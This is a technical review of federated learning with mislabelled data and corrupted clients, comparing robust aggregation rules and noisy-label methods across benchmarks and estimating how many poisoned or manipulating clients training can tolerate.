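About 39.5% of the labels in Clothing1M are wrong. Jiang and colleagues divided its million images among 100 clients, with five taking part in each of 40 rounds. Federated averaging reached 69.3% accuracy in its best round. It is unknown how much the wrong labels contributed to the remaining errors, because the million images have no complete set of correct labels to train on for comparison. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet, and each client took part in only two rounds on average.

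### Human errors against artificial ones

Two studies tested federated averaging with both human and artificial label errors, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and about 40% wrong labels overall. They found opposite results on CIFAR-10.

| Study | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-10, artificial | CIFAR-100, human | CIFAR-100, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (F1) | 73.0% | 44.5% | 55.6% | 26.1% |
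| Peng and colleagues (accuracy) | 69.1% | 72.8% | 50.9% | 40.7% |

Peng and colleagues also report F1, which differs from accuracy by at most one point here, so the different scores are not the reason. But the studies differ in several other ways.

| Condition | Jiang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 10 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Noise rate of clients, artificial | 0 to 80% | 40% at every client |
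| Wrong classes, artificial | Any class | From one class to all others, depending on the client |
| Rounds, artificial | 120 | 200 for CIFAR-10, 250 for CIFAR-100 |
| Rounds, human | 120 | 300 |

The unequal noise in FNBench, where half of the clients have more than 40% wrong labels in the artificial test, may be part of the explanation but cannot be all of it. In the milder artificial test, no client has more than 40% wrong labels and the overall rate is only 20%. Federated averaging still scored 62.7% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points less than with twice as many human errors. It scored lower in the milder artificial test than with human errors on all three splits of both CIFAR datasets.

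The pattern of the errors may matter too. Human mistakes mostly concern similar classes, so they are less likely than symmetric noise to swamp every rare class at a client. But pair-flip noise has the same advantage, and accuracy under it was only 63.8% at an overall rate of 20%. Another possible reason is that people label clear pictures correctly and make their mistakes on unclear ones, so the network can learn each class from clean, typical examples. Artificial noise mislabels clear and unclear pictures equally often.

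That advantage should shrink as the network begins to memorise wrong labels. After 60 rounds, Peng and colleagues' networks reproduced 64% of the human errors they had trained on in CIFAR-10N, compared with 36% of the artificial errors in CIFAR-10. Networks train on an average image 60 times in FNBench but 1,500 times in Peng and colleagues' runs with human errors. On evenly divided CIFAR-10N, federated averaging scored 88.4% in FNBench and 76.1% in the tests by Li, Funk and colleagues, whose schedule had 750 passes. The 12-point difference fits this explanation, although the two studies also had different numbers of clients.

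In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the runs with human errors lasted 100 rounds longer than the CIFAR-10 runs with artificial ones, which gave the models more time to memorise mistakes. The extra rounds may have widened the gap, but they probably didn't create all of it. Even when only its best ten rounds counted, FedRG, a method designed for noisy labels, scored 81.8% with human errors and 85.8% with artificial ones.

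A further reason is that human errors are similar across many clients. In Peng and colleagues' artificial noise, one client may label cats as dogs while another labels them as ships, and these errors partly cancel when the server averages the models. When the researchers made all clients favour the same confusions, a model without their method's trust weights lost 2.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. This test used only one random seed and a loss function less sensitive to noise than the usual one, but it suggests that shared confusions could explain a good part of the 3.7-point gap on CIFAR-10.

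On CIFAR-100, human errors reduced the accuracy of federated averaging less than artificial noise did in both studies. The difference was 29 points in FNBench and 10 in Peng and colleagues' test. The artificial noise in Peng and colleagues' test was more scattered than on CIFAR-10. Only one of the 20 clients had each class mislabeled as a single other class, compared with nine on CIFAR-10, and most had errors spread over dozens of classes. Such scattered noise leaves a client's rare labels mostly wrong.

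Human errors in CIFAR-100N are also very unequal between classes, whereas the artificial noise affected all classes about equally. Annotators gave the right label less than half the time for 25 of the 100 classes, so the error rate across the other 75 must be below the overall average of 40%. A network can do well on those 75 classes even if it fails on many of the other 25.

On CIFAR-100, FedRG, a method designed for noisy labels, handled artificial errors better than human ones. Its best ten rounds averaged 65.1% accuracy with artificial errors and 59.7% with human errors. Plain federated averaging, however, lost more accuracy to the scattered artificial errors.

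## How much more can methods designed for bad data tolerate?

In the best published results, methods designed for bad data score 15 to 27 points higher than federated averaging when 40% of the labels are wrong. Only part of that gain comes from handling wrong labels, and a method that scores highest in one benchmark can score lower than federated averaging in another. Some methods change how the server combines the clients' models. Others identify clients with many wrong labels, and the newest evaluate each label separately.

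### Aggregation rules that ignore outliers

Suppose five clients send the updates 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 for one parameter. Plain averaging gives 4. Three robust rules give lower results.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest | 2.33 |
| Krum | Returns the update closest to its nearest neighbours | 2 |

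In its original form, Krum compares each update with its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ of the $n$ clients may be bad. With five clients and one bad one, it compares each update with two neighbours. If the updates are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, the sum of squared distances is 1 for each of the 2s, 2 for the 1 and the 3, and 181 for the 12.

If the client that sent 12 has false labels, the honest average is 2, and all three rules come close to it. But that client could be the only hospital that treats skin cancer. The honest average is then 4, and the rules have thrown out the only update that could teach the model about skin cancer. The three rules would give the same results if the hospital had sent 5 or 1,000.

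In a neural network, the median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum keeps one client's whole model and, as Jiang and colleagues point out, loses what all the other clients have learned. Their benchmark, FNBench, shows how much this matters when clients differ. In the table, human annotators mislabelled about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the columns differ only in how the images are divided among clients. The RFA rule uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models.

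| Rule | Even split | Dirichlet 1.0 | Dirichlet 0.5 | At most five classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 88.4% | 83.4% | 73.0% | 64.1% |
| RFA | 88.2% | 84.1% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| Median | 85.9% | 81.3% | 71.1% | 33.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 85.8% | 77.7% | 64.0% | 47.6% |
| Krum | 75.6% | 59.2% | 29.9% | 15.1% |

Krum trails plain averaging by 13 points on the even split and by 49 on the most skewed one. The wrong labels are the same in both cases, so the larger gap must come from the skew. This agrees with the proof that plain averaging can beat robust rules when only labels are wrong and clients differ greatly.

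Krum came last among the four robust rules in all the main tests, and last among all 18 methods in ten of the twelve CIFAR-10 tests with artificial noise. With 40% symmetric noise, the median beat plain averaging by 2 to 5 points on all three CIFAR-10 splits. But with 20% pair-flip noise and at most five classes per client, the median scored 38.2%, compared with 54.3% for plain averaging.

### Finding the clients with wrong labels

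A server can also try to find the noisy clients and repair their labels. Xu, Chen and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2022 as *FedCorr*. It relies on the shape of a model's predictions. After training on clean labels, predictions cluster tightly around one point per class, but wrong labels scatter them in many directions. Each client measures this scatter by estimating the local dimension around a prediction $x$ from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

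$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

In a space of many dimensions, most neighbours lie almost as far away as the farthest one, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. FedCorr uses the average of this estimate over a client's predictions.

1. The clients train one after another, and each sends its score to the server along with its model.
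2. After every client has had a turn, the server fits two bell curves to the clients' accumulated scores and assigns each client to a clean or a noisy group.
3. Each noisy client fits two bell curves to the losses of its own examples. The share of examples in the high-loss group is its estimated noise rate. It replaces the most suspicious labels with the global model's predictions where these are confident.
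4. After several repetitions of these steps (five for CIFAR-10), only clients with low estimated noise train the model. The others then correct more of their labels with it.
5. All clients finish with ordinary federated averaging on the corrected labels.

Xu and colleagues tested FedCorr on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and an even split of the data. They chose noisy clients at random, gave each its own noise rate, and replaced that share of its labels with random draws from all ten classes. The third column gives the expected share of labels that end up wrong, and the scores are each run's best test accuracy.

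| Noisy clients | Nominal noise rate of noisy clients | Wrong labels overall | Federated averaging | FedCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 50–100% | 27% | 88.3% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 0–100% | 36% | 82.9% | 91.5% |
| 60% | 50–100% | 41% | 81.2% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 50–100% | 54% | 72.0% | 90.6% |

With 80% noisy clients, FedCorr was only 3 points below its clean score. This is consistent with the limit of one half for Byzantine clients, because the noise was much milder than an attack. About 46% of a class's labels were still right, and each of the nine wrong labels made up only 6%. If every mislabeled example in a class had been given the same wrong label, that label would have outnumbered the right one by 54 to 46. About 20 clients also had no wrong labels, and their data covered every class.

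FedCorr's advantage mostly disappears without such a clean group. When Peng and colleagues gave all 20 clients 40% wrong labels, FedCorr reached 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and federated averaging reached 72.8%, but FedCorr's standard deviation was 6.6 points, about twice the gain. Wen and colleagues tested ten clients with strong skew and 40% noise at every client, and FedCorr scored below federated averaging under three of four noise patterns.

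FedCorr's strength comes more from its one-client-at-a-time schedule than from correcting labels. Xu and colleagues found that, at the highest noise level, dropping the schedule lowered accuracy by 18 points, to roughly the level of federated averaging, while leaving out the correction lowered it by only 1.8 points. The schedule also added 8 points when every label was right, so part of its benefit does not come from handling noise.

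### Clients that look noisy because their classes are rare

Loss is a poor sign of wrong labels when the data are skewed. A model makes larger errors on classes that are rare in its training data, so a client with many rare classes can have a high loss even if all its labels are right. FedNoRo, a method from 2023, therefore compares the clients' losses class by class. *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) builds its method, FedELC, on the same detection step.

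FedELC starts with 20 rounds of almost ordinary federated averaging. Each client then uses the global model to compute its average loss for every class and sends these averages to the server, which divides the clients into a cleaner and a noisier group. The noisier clients then treat their labels as adjustable, whereas in FedNoRo they learn partly from the global model's predictions.

Each adjustable label starts as a list of scores, with 10 for the given class and 0 for every other class. With ten classes, these scores correspond to a 99.96% probability that the label is right. Training changes the scores together with the model's parameters. One part of the loss moves the label towards the model's prediction, another keeps it near the original label, and a third rewards confident predictions. The server also gives less weight to noisy clients whose models lie far from the others, but even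 the most distant one keeps 37% of its usual weight before the server rescales the weights to sum to one. Unlike Krum, FedELC therefore always gives every client some weight.

In FNBench, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 40% symmetric noise overall, FedELC scored 57.7% on CIFAR-10 and FedNoRo 57.3%, compared with 44.5% for federated averaging. On human errors, they scored 82.3% and 81.4%, compared with 73.0%. But finding noisy clients can't explain the result on human errors. Jiang, Xue and colleagues found that about 40% of the labels were wrong in both the "clean" and the "noisy" group, because the annotators made the errors before the researchers divided the images among clients.

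A more likely explanation is that both methods correct for skew. Suppose 90% of a client's images show dogs and 10% show cats. In ordinary training, the model can lower its loss by predicting "dog" more often. Both methods add the logarithm of each class's share to the model's scores during local training, which here gives "dog" a head start of $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ over "cat". To recognise a cat, the model then has to learn to score "cat" higher, and it keeps that higher score when the client removes the head start.

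The FNBench scores fit this explanation. On the same human labels, FedELC beat federated averaging by 14 points when each client had at most five classes, by 9 points at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and by 1 point at 1.0. On the even split it was about 1 point worse. At 0.5, FedProx gained 6 of those 9 points over federated averaging by keeping local models from drifting too far from the global one, with no special treatment of wrong labels.

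### Judging each label by the look of the image

FedRG, a 2026 method by Wen and colleagues, avoids the problem of rare classes because it does not use losses to find wrong labels. The clients first train a network, without any labels, to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. Images that look alike therefore tend to get similar representations, whatever their labels.

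Each client sorts these representations into clusters, ten in most of the experiments. For image $i$, let $\gamma_{i,g}$ be the probability that it belongs to cluster $g$, and for each class $c$ let $\beta_{c,g}$ describe how the images labelled $c$ are spread over the clusters. The score for a label $\tilde y_i$ is

$$P_i=\sum_g \beta_{\tilde y_i,g}\,\gamma_{i,g}.$$

Suppose there are two clusters, and 80% of images labelled "cat" fall into the first and 20% into the second. An image labelled "cat" that belongs to the clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 scores $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is 0.26 and the label is suspicious. The client then divides its labels into two groups, those that are likely clean and those that are likely wrong.

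FedRG trains on the suspicious labels instead of discarding them, using a learned estimate of how each client tends to confuse the classes. It also trains on all labels with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss function that limits the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and 40% noise. With localised noise, wrong labels can only come from classes that the client holds.

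| Noise | Federated averaging | Symmetric cross-entropy alone | FedRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 42.6% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Symmetric, localised | 34.2% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Pair-flip | 43.9% | 48.3% | 64.9% |
| Pair-flip, localised | 44.4% | 45.5% | 61.5% |

Under symmetric noise, the loss function alone accounts for most of the gain. Under pair-flip noise, it adds only 1 to 4 points, and FedRG's other parts add another 16 to 17. Five other methods in the comparison have identical scores for both kinds of symmetric noise, which looks like a copying error, so their results deserve less weight.

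### A second opinion and the client's habits

FedSO, which Peng and colleagues introduced in late 2026, also scores labels individually, but the models it uses to score them are trained on labels. Each client splits its data into two halves. One global model, called a teacher, trains on all clients' first halves and scores the labels in their second halves, while another teacher does the reverse. Each teacher scores only labels it has not trained on, so it cannot have memorised them.

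A teacher's doubts are not proof of an error, because the image may simply be hard to recognise. FedSO therefore combines the teacher's prediction with the client's own labelling habits by Bayes' rule. If $q$ is the teacher's probability for the class on the label, the odds that the label is right are

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\lambda ,$$

where $w$ is the trust in the label. The factor $\lambda$ compares how often the client keeps this label when it is right with how often it writes it under images of the other classes that the teacher considers plausible.

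Suppose there are 100 equally common classes and 40% of each client's labels are wrong. A client has labelled an image "otter", and the teacher gives that class a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

- If the client scatters its errors over all 99 wrong classes, it writes "otter" under 60% of the otters but under only 0.4% of the images of any other class. Then $\lambda=0.6/(0.4/99)=148.5$, and the trust is 89%.
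- If the client labels 40% of its beavers "otter", and the teacher thinks the image shows a beaver, then $\lambda=0.6/0.4=1.5$, and the trust is only 7%.

The same prediction thus leads to opposite conclusions for two clients. Each client has to estimate its labeling habits from its own noisy labels. It alternates between inferring the true classes from its current estimates and using those classes to update the estimates.

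A final model, the student, then trains on all the original labels, with each label's loss multiplied by its trust. If the trust values were exact, the weighted loss would on average equal the loss over the correctly labelled examples alone. The clients don't have to guess the correct class for a wrong label. When Peng and colleagues replaced the distrusted labels instead, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.8 on CIFAR-100.

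Both parts of the procedure are necessary. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 61.4% accuracy when the teachers' probabilities were used directly as weights, compared with 62.4% with equal weights. The probabilities gave almost no weight to wrong labels, but they also rejected 71% of the correct ones. When FedSO also included the clients' habits, it rejected 12% of the correct labels and reached 68.0% accuracy.

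### How much of the gain comes from trust?

FedSO's lead over federated averaging comes from its trust weights, from starting with a network already trained on the clients' images without labels, and from using symmetric cross-entropy. Peng and colleagues also tested versions that had only some of these components, on data where 40% of every client's labels were wrong, so the gain can be divided among the components.

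| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 72.8% | 40.7% |
| With training on unlabelled images first | 71.6% | 50.6% |
| With symmetric cross-entropy as well | 82.1% | 62.4% |
| With trust weights as well (FedSO) | 87.8% | 68.0% |

When introduced after symmetric cross-entropy, the trust weights add 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on CIFAR-100, which is 38% and 21% of the total gain. The order matters because their effects partly overlap. Without symmetric cross-entropy, the trust weights add 13 points on both datasets, and introducing symmetric cross-entropy afterwards adds only another 3 or 4.

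This happens because symmetric cross-entropy multiplies the usual correction by about $0.1+9.2p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label. At $p=0.01$ the factor is about 0.2, and at $p=0.5$ it is 4.7. The model therefore learns little from labels to which it gives low probability, many of which are wrong. It also learns little from correct labels on difficult images, and trust weights can't fully undo this.

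The early training without labels also helps some older methods. INCV, from 2019, also checks labels with models trained on the other half of the data, but it discards suspicious labels instead of weighting them. Starting from FedSO's pretrained network raised INCV's accuracy from 72.9% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10, 1.6 points below FedSO, and from 42.4% to 62.2% on CIFAR-100.

FedSO's extra steps also add training time. Pretraining takes 100 rounds on the CIFAR datasets, and the teachers take another 120, although 40 gave the same accuracy. The student trains for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, the same number as federated averaging.

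A method can also raise the average while doing worse on a rare class. On the brain scans, FedSO had an average recall of 49.3% over the five types of bleeding, compared with 43.1% for FedRG, the next-best method. But FedSO recognised only 5% of epidural bleeds, the rarest type, while FedRG recognised 10%. FedSO's use of class frequencies could be a reason. In the CIFAR tests, taking account of how rarely a client uses a label helped to catch wrong labels, but it also made the client reject more correct labels of its rare classes.

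Peng and colleagues tested only one artificial noise rate, 40%, and did not train on clean labels for comparison. Their results show how much accuracy FedSO gains at that rate, but not the rate at which it would fail.

### How much extra noise the gains are worth

FNBench tested two levels of symmetric noise, so its scores can be converted into noise rates. For the best of the 18 methods at 40% wrong labels, the table shows the estimated share of wrong labels at which federated averaging would have had the same score. The estimates assume that federated averaging's accuracy falls in a straight line between the two noise levels.

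| Task and split | Federated averaging, 20% wrong | Federated averaging, 40% wrong | Best method, 40% wrong | Equivalent noise for federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 73.4% | 54.2% | 67.7% (symmetric cross-entropy) | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 62.7% | 44.5% | 57.7% (FedELC) | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, shards | 60.1% | 38.7% | 56.1% (FedLSR) | 24% |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | 40.1% | 27.2% | 32.9% (FedELC) | 31% |
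| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 0.5 | 39.6% | 26.1% | 32.1% (FedELC) | 31% |
| CIFAR-100, shards | 32.3% | 20.5% | 28.7% (DivideMix) | 26% |

With every method, 40% wrong labels did more harm than 20% did with federated averaging. The best method in each test offset between 9 and 16 percentage points of noise, but a user would have to choose a method before knowing which was best.

That choice is difficult because no method came first in every test. FedELC came first in nine of the twelve CIFAR-10 tests with artificial noise. In the twelve CIFAR-100 tests with artificial noise, Co-teaching came first in six. It trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from. With human errors on CIFAR-100, plain federated averaging beat all 17 other methods on the even split and at a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0. FedLSR came first in one of the CIFAR-10 tests but scored below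 6% in every CIFAR-100 test with artificial noise.

Jiang and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers, so some methods might do better with tuning. Xuefeng Jiang is the first author of the benchmark and of the papers that introduced FedELC and FedLSR. That doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it is a reason to look at how the same methods do in other researchers' tests.

### Rankings that reverse

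The results of the two largest comparisons differ even on which methods are better than federated averaging. Both comparisons include CIFAR-10N with the same human labeling errors and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table shows each method's lead over federated averaging, in points.

| Method | Jiang and colleagues (F1) | Peng and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| FedELC | +9.3 | +1.1 |
| FedNoRo | +8.5 | −3.6 |
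| Symmetric cross-entropy | −12.5 | +10.4 |
| Co-teaching | −13.3 | +6.2 |
| FedRN | −26.2 | +5.3 |

The different protocols might explain the reversal. Training uses each image an average of about 60 times in FNBench and 1,500 times in Peng and colleagues' test. Only ten of FNBench's 100 clients take part in each round, so the mix of classes changes from round to round, while Peng and colleagues always use all 20. FNBench's clients also hold fewer images (500 on average instead of 2,500), and the two tests use different random draws to divide the images. The different scores don't explain the reversal, because FedNoRo is also 3.7 points behind in Peng and colleagues' test when measured by F1.

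The length of training probably matters most. Symmetric cross-entropy and Co-teaching protect against memorisation, but the model learns less from difficult examples. In a short run, the model has little time to memorise anything, so it gets this drawback without the benefit. The protection is worthwhile in long runs, where memorisation does great damage to federated averaging.

An experiment in FNBench suggests why FedNoRo and FedELC show the opposite pattern. With 20% symmetric noise and a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, Jiang and colleagues varied only the batch size, which changes how many corrections a client makes per round. At a batch size of 128, FedELC beat federated averaging by 5.5 points and FedNoRo beat it by 4.7. At 32, with about four times as many corrections, FedELC trailed federated averaging by 1.6 points and FedNoRo trailed it by 1.2. Their advantage shrinks as clients train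 more, which fits their weaker results in the longer runs of Peng and colleagues. Nobody has varied the number of rounds or clients separately on CIFAR-10N, so the exact cause is still unknown.

A change in the noise pattern alone can reverse which method performs better. In tests by Wen and colleagues, FedNoRo beat federated averaging by 9 points when symmetric errors stayed within each client's own classes, but lost by 2 points when the errors could come from any class.

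### What a method knows in advance

Some rules require an estimate of how many clients are bad. The trimmed mean uses it to set how many values to drop, and Krum uses it to set how many neighbours to compare. Jiang and colleagues set the bad share to 0.3 for both, the top of the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3. No number would have been right, since 99 of the 100 clients in the artificial tests had at least some wrong labels. If the trimmed mean drops three of ten values at each end, only four remain, even when all ten clients have something useful to contribute. The median and RFA do not need this estimate.

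Co-teaching has a similar setting for the share of high-loss examples to ignore. Jiang and colleagues fixed it at 20%, which happens to be the overall noise rate in their milder tests. All seven of Co-teaching's wins on the CIFAR datasets with artificial noise were at the 20% noise rate, and none were at 40%. A user who does not know the noise rate could easily choose a worse value.

Other assumptions are less obvious. FedCorr and FedNoRo always divide the clients into two groups, even if all clients have the same noise rate. FedSO assumes that every client labels at least half of each class correctly. This is not true for 25 classes of CIFAR-100N, but FedSO still beat the next-best method on that dataset by 2.8 points.

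A trusted dataset at the server is the most valuable advance knowledge. The server can use it to identify honest clients even when most are not, so the limit of one half no longer applies. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists RHFL, FedNed and FedDSHAR as methods that need additional data of some kind. FNBench left out RHFL and FedNed for this reason. If the additional data have clean labels, the fair comparison is with a model that also trains on them, because a few thousand correct labels can help a lot by themselves.

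Extra data do not help a method that looks for the wrong kind of corruption. FedNed searches for clients with extremely noisy labels. Peng and colleagues gave it 128 unlabelled images at the server, which no other method received. Every client had a similar noise rate, so FedNed never flagged one and only carried out federated averaging. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.8%, the same as federated averaging alone.

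## What fraction of deliberately corrupted clients can training survive?

In simulations with thousands of clients, plain averaging lost at most a few points of accuracy when one client in a thousand had poisoned data. The damage was large when a fifth of the clients sent manipulated updates. Overall accuracy may barely change even when an attack makes the model fail on one class or on inputs the attacker chose.

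### How many clients could an attacker control?

Researchers usually assume that an attacker controls a large share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy assumed 20% to 50%. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls 20% a common benchmark, and *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) still uses it.

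Shejwalkar and colleagues object that no attacker could reach such fractions in a large service. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. They estimate a price of $25 per device, so buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker who took over other people's phones instead would also have to spend money and stay undetected throughout training, and could earn more by using that access for bank fraud.

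One estimate puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates, which require deeper access to the device. For a billion phones, that is one million and 100,000. These limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not counts of compromised phones. They also assume that the service can keep out fake accounts.

That assumption doesn't hold everywhere. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes two lines of research. One assumes an attacker has taken over less than 1% of real clients, which suits well-protected services such as Gboard or Apple's Siri. The other assumes more than 10% of clients are fake, which could happen in an app built on third-party software or in training among the users of a social network.

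In a small federation, the corrupted fraction cannot be low unless it is zero. If ten hospitals train a model together, one corrupted hospital is 10% of the clients.

### Large systems with few bad clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging in three simulated systems where attackers tried to reduce the model's overall accuracy by having poisoned clients train on mislabelled examples. The table shows the accuracies from the paper's introduction.

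| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | Poisoned data at 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates at 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned data caused losses of at most 2 points. Manipulated updates caused losses of 4 to 10 points, although they came from a tenth as many clients. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because the paper's results section instead gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for manipulated updates.

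Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to the random choice of clients. When bad clients are rare, most rounds contain none. The next table shows how often a round has no bad clients if the server draws 50 clients from a large population.

| Bad clients in the population | Average number per round | Rounds without any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
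| 1% | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 2% | 1 | 36.4% |
| 20% | 10 | about 0.001% |

The scoring also favours the defender because it uses each run's best accuracy in any round. In these experiments, a single manipulated update was enough to stop all further learning under plain averaging. On FEMNIST, with 0.01% bad clients, the server would on average draw the first one after about 200 of the 500 rounds. The best score may therefore come from a model trained before any bad client took part, and the final model may be much worse. A company could return to the earlier model only if it had kept a copy and could tell that it was better.

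Robust rules did well against both threats, losing less than one point in most settings with 1% bad clients. Even norm-bounding, which shrinks every update above a fixed length and then averages as usual, did this well. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients manipulating their updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points. But with 10% bad clients on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean, whose theoretical guarantee extends to higher fractions, lost more than norm-bounding.

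Limiting each client's data also helps against poisoning. In the main tests, each bad client could train on 20,000 or 50,000 poisoned examples, whereas an honest client had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Training on more examples takes more steps, which produces a larger update. The server cannot count a client's examples directly, but the training software on the device could enforce a limit if the attacker controls only the data.

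Khan and colleagues later ran a larger test with posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of the site's roughly 300,000 users was one client. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server drew 50 clients to train a small language model, and the bad clients manipulated their updates. When 20% of all clients (about 60,000) were bad, the attack did large damage. Below 2%, it had no effect on plain averaging, though the paper gives this threshold as 5% elsewhere.

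With just under 2% of clients corrupted, almost two thirds of the rounds include at least one corrupted client, so luck in sampling clients cannot explain this result. In theory, one corrupted client is enough to ruin a plain average. The result must therefore depend on the manipulation that Khan and colleagues chose. Their server also passed the average through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step and so limits how far a single round can move the model, which may have weakened the attack.

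All three papers that argue for low fractions share an author, Amir Houmansadr, so evidence from other groups is useful. *XFED* (2026) reports a simulation with 10,000 clients in which the server drew 1% of them each round. As the share of clients with manipulated updates rose from 1% to 30%, the damage increased until the model was nearly unusable. A large population therefore protects training mainly by keeping the attacker's share small, and size alone doesn't help much when that share is high.

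### When half of one round is bad

Random selection can also work against the server. In the earlier example of 20 bad clients among 100, with 10 drawn per round, the probability of drawing exactly $k$ bad ones is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} .$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the 20 bad clients and $10-k$ of the 80 honest ones, and the denominator counts all possible draws.

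| Bad clients among the ten | Share of rounds | Expected rounds out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 32.2 |
| 2 | 31.8% | 38.2 |
| 3 | 20.9% | 25.1 |
| 4 | 8.4% | 10.1 |
| 5 or more | 2.5% | 3.1 |

The median reaches its breakdown point when five of the ten clients in a round are bad, and there is a 95% chance that this happens at least once in 120 rounds. A proof that the median withstands any fraction of bad clients below one half therefore does not guarantee that this system is safe, even though only 20% of its clients are bad.

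Rules that tolerate fewer bad clients fail more often. An engineer who expects 20% bad clients might set the trimmed mean to drop the two highest and two lowest of ten values. It then can't tolerate three or more bad clients, which the server draws in 32% of rounds. Dropping four values at each end reduces the share of rounds with too many bad clients to 2.5%, but leaves only two values to average. Three bad clients in ten also exceeds the theoretical limit of one quarter that applies when honest clients differ strongly ($B^2=2$).

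One round of manipulated updates could wipe out all previous training, whereas later rounds can correct at least part of the error that poisoned clients introduce. Norm-bounding limits the harm in either case because it prevents any client from moving the average far in one round.

The risk rises steeply with the share of bad clients. The following figures again assume that the server draws ten clients out of 100.

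| Bad clients in the population | Rounds with five or more | Expected rounds out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 13.8% | 16.6 |
| 40% | 36.1% | 43.4 |

Drawing more clients per round makes bad majorities much rarer. If the server draws 50 from a large population with 20% bad clients, half or more of them are bad in only about one round in 480,000. For a sample of $C$ clients and a bad share $\rho$ below one half, the probability is at most

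$$\bigl(4\rho(1-\rho)\bigr)^{C/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $C$ grows. *DROP* (2025) gives one minus this expression as a lower limit on the probability, but that formula is valid only when most clients are malicious. For 20% bad clients and a sample of ten, it would give 89%, while the true figure is about 3%.

Plain averaging does not benefit from larger samples in the same way, because one manipulated update can ruin it. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that drawing more clients made such attacks worse. The chance of drawing a bad client also grows with the number of rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) considers the extreme case of one client per round. If a share $\beta$ of the clients is bad, the server avoids all of them for $T$ rounds with probability $(1-\beta)^T$, which is 0.7% for 1% bad clients and 500 rounds.

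Many experiments leave out this randomness and let a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that this exaggerates the threat. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a sample of ten. But an attacker who needs four bad clients in the sample only occasionally would need to control far fewer. With 20 bad clients, at least four would be sampled in 11% of rounds.

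### Small federations

When every client takes part in every round, the corrupted fraction stays constant, so no round has more corrupted clients than average and none is free of them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, simulated this setting with 20 or 50 clients. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, two training procedures, and even and skewed data. Success is the share of the chosen inputs that the model misread as the attacker intended.

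| What the bad clients did | What they corrupted | Overall accuracy | Success on chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 71.2% | – |
| Sent random noise | Updates | 50.3% | – |
| Reversed the sign of their updates | Updates | 54.2% | – |
| Relabelled a chosen class | Data | 70.1% | 9.1% |
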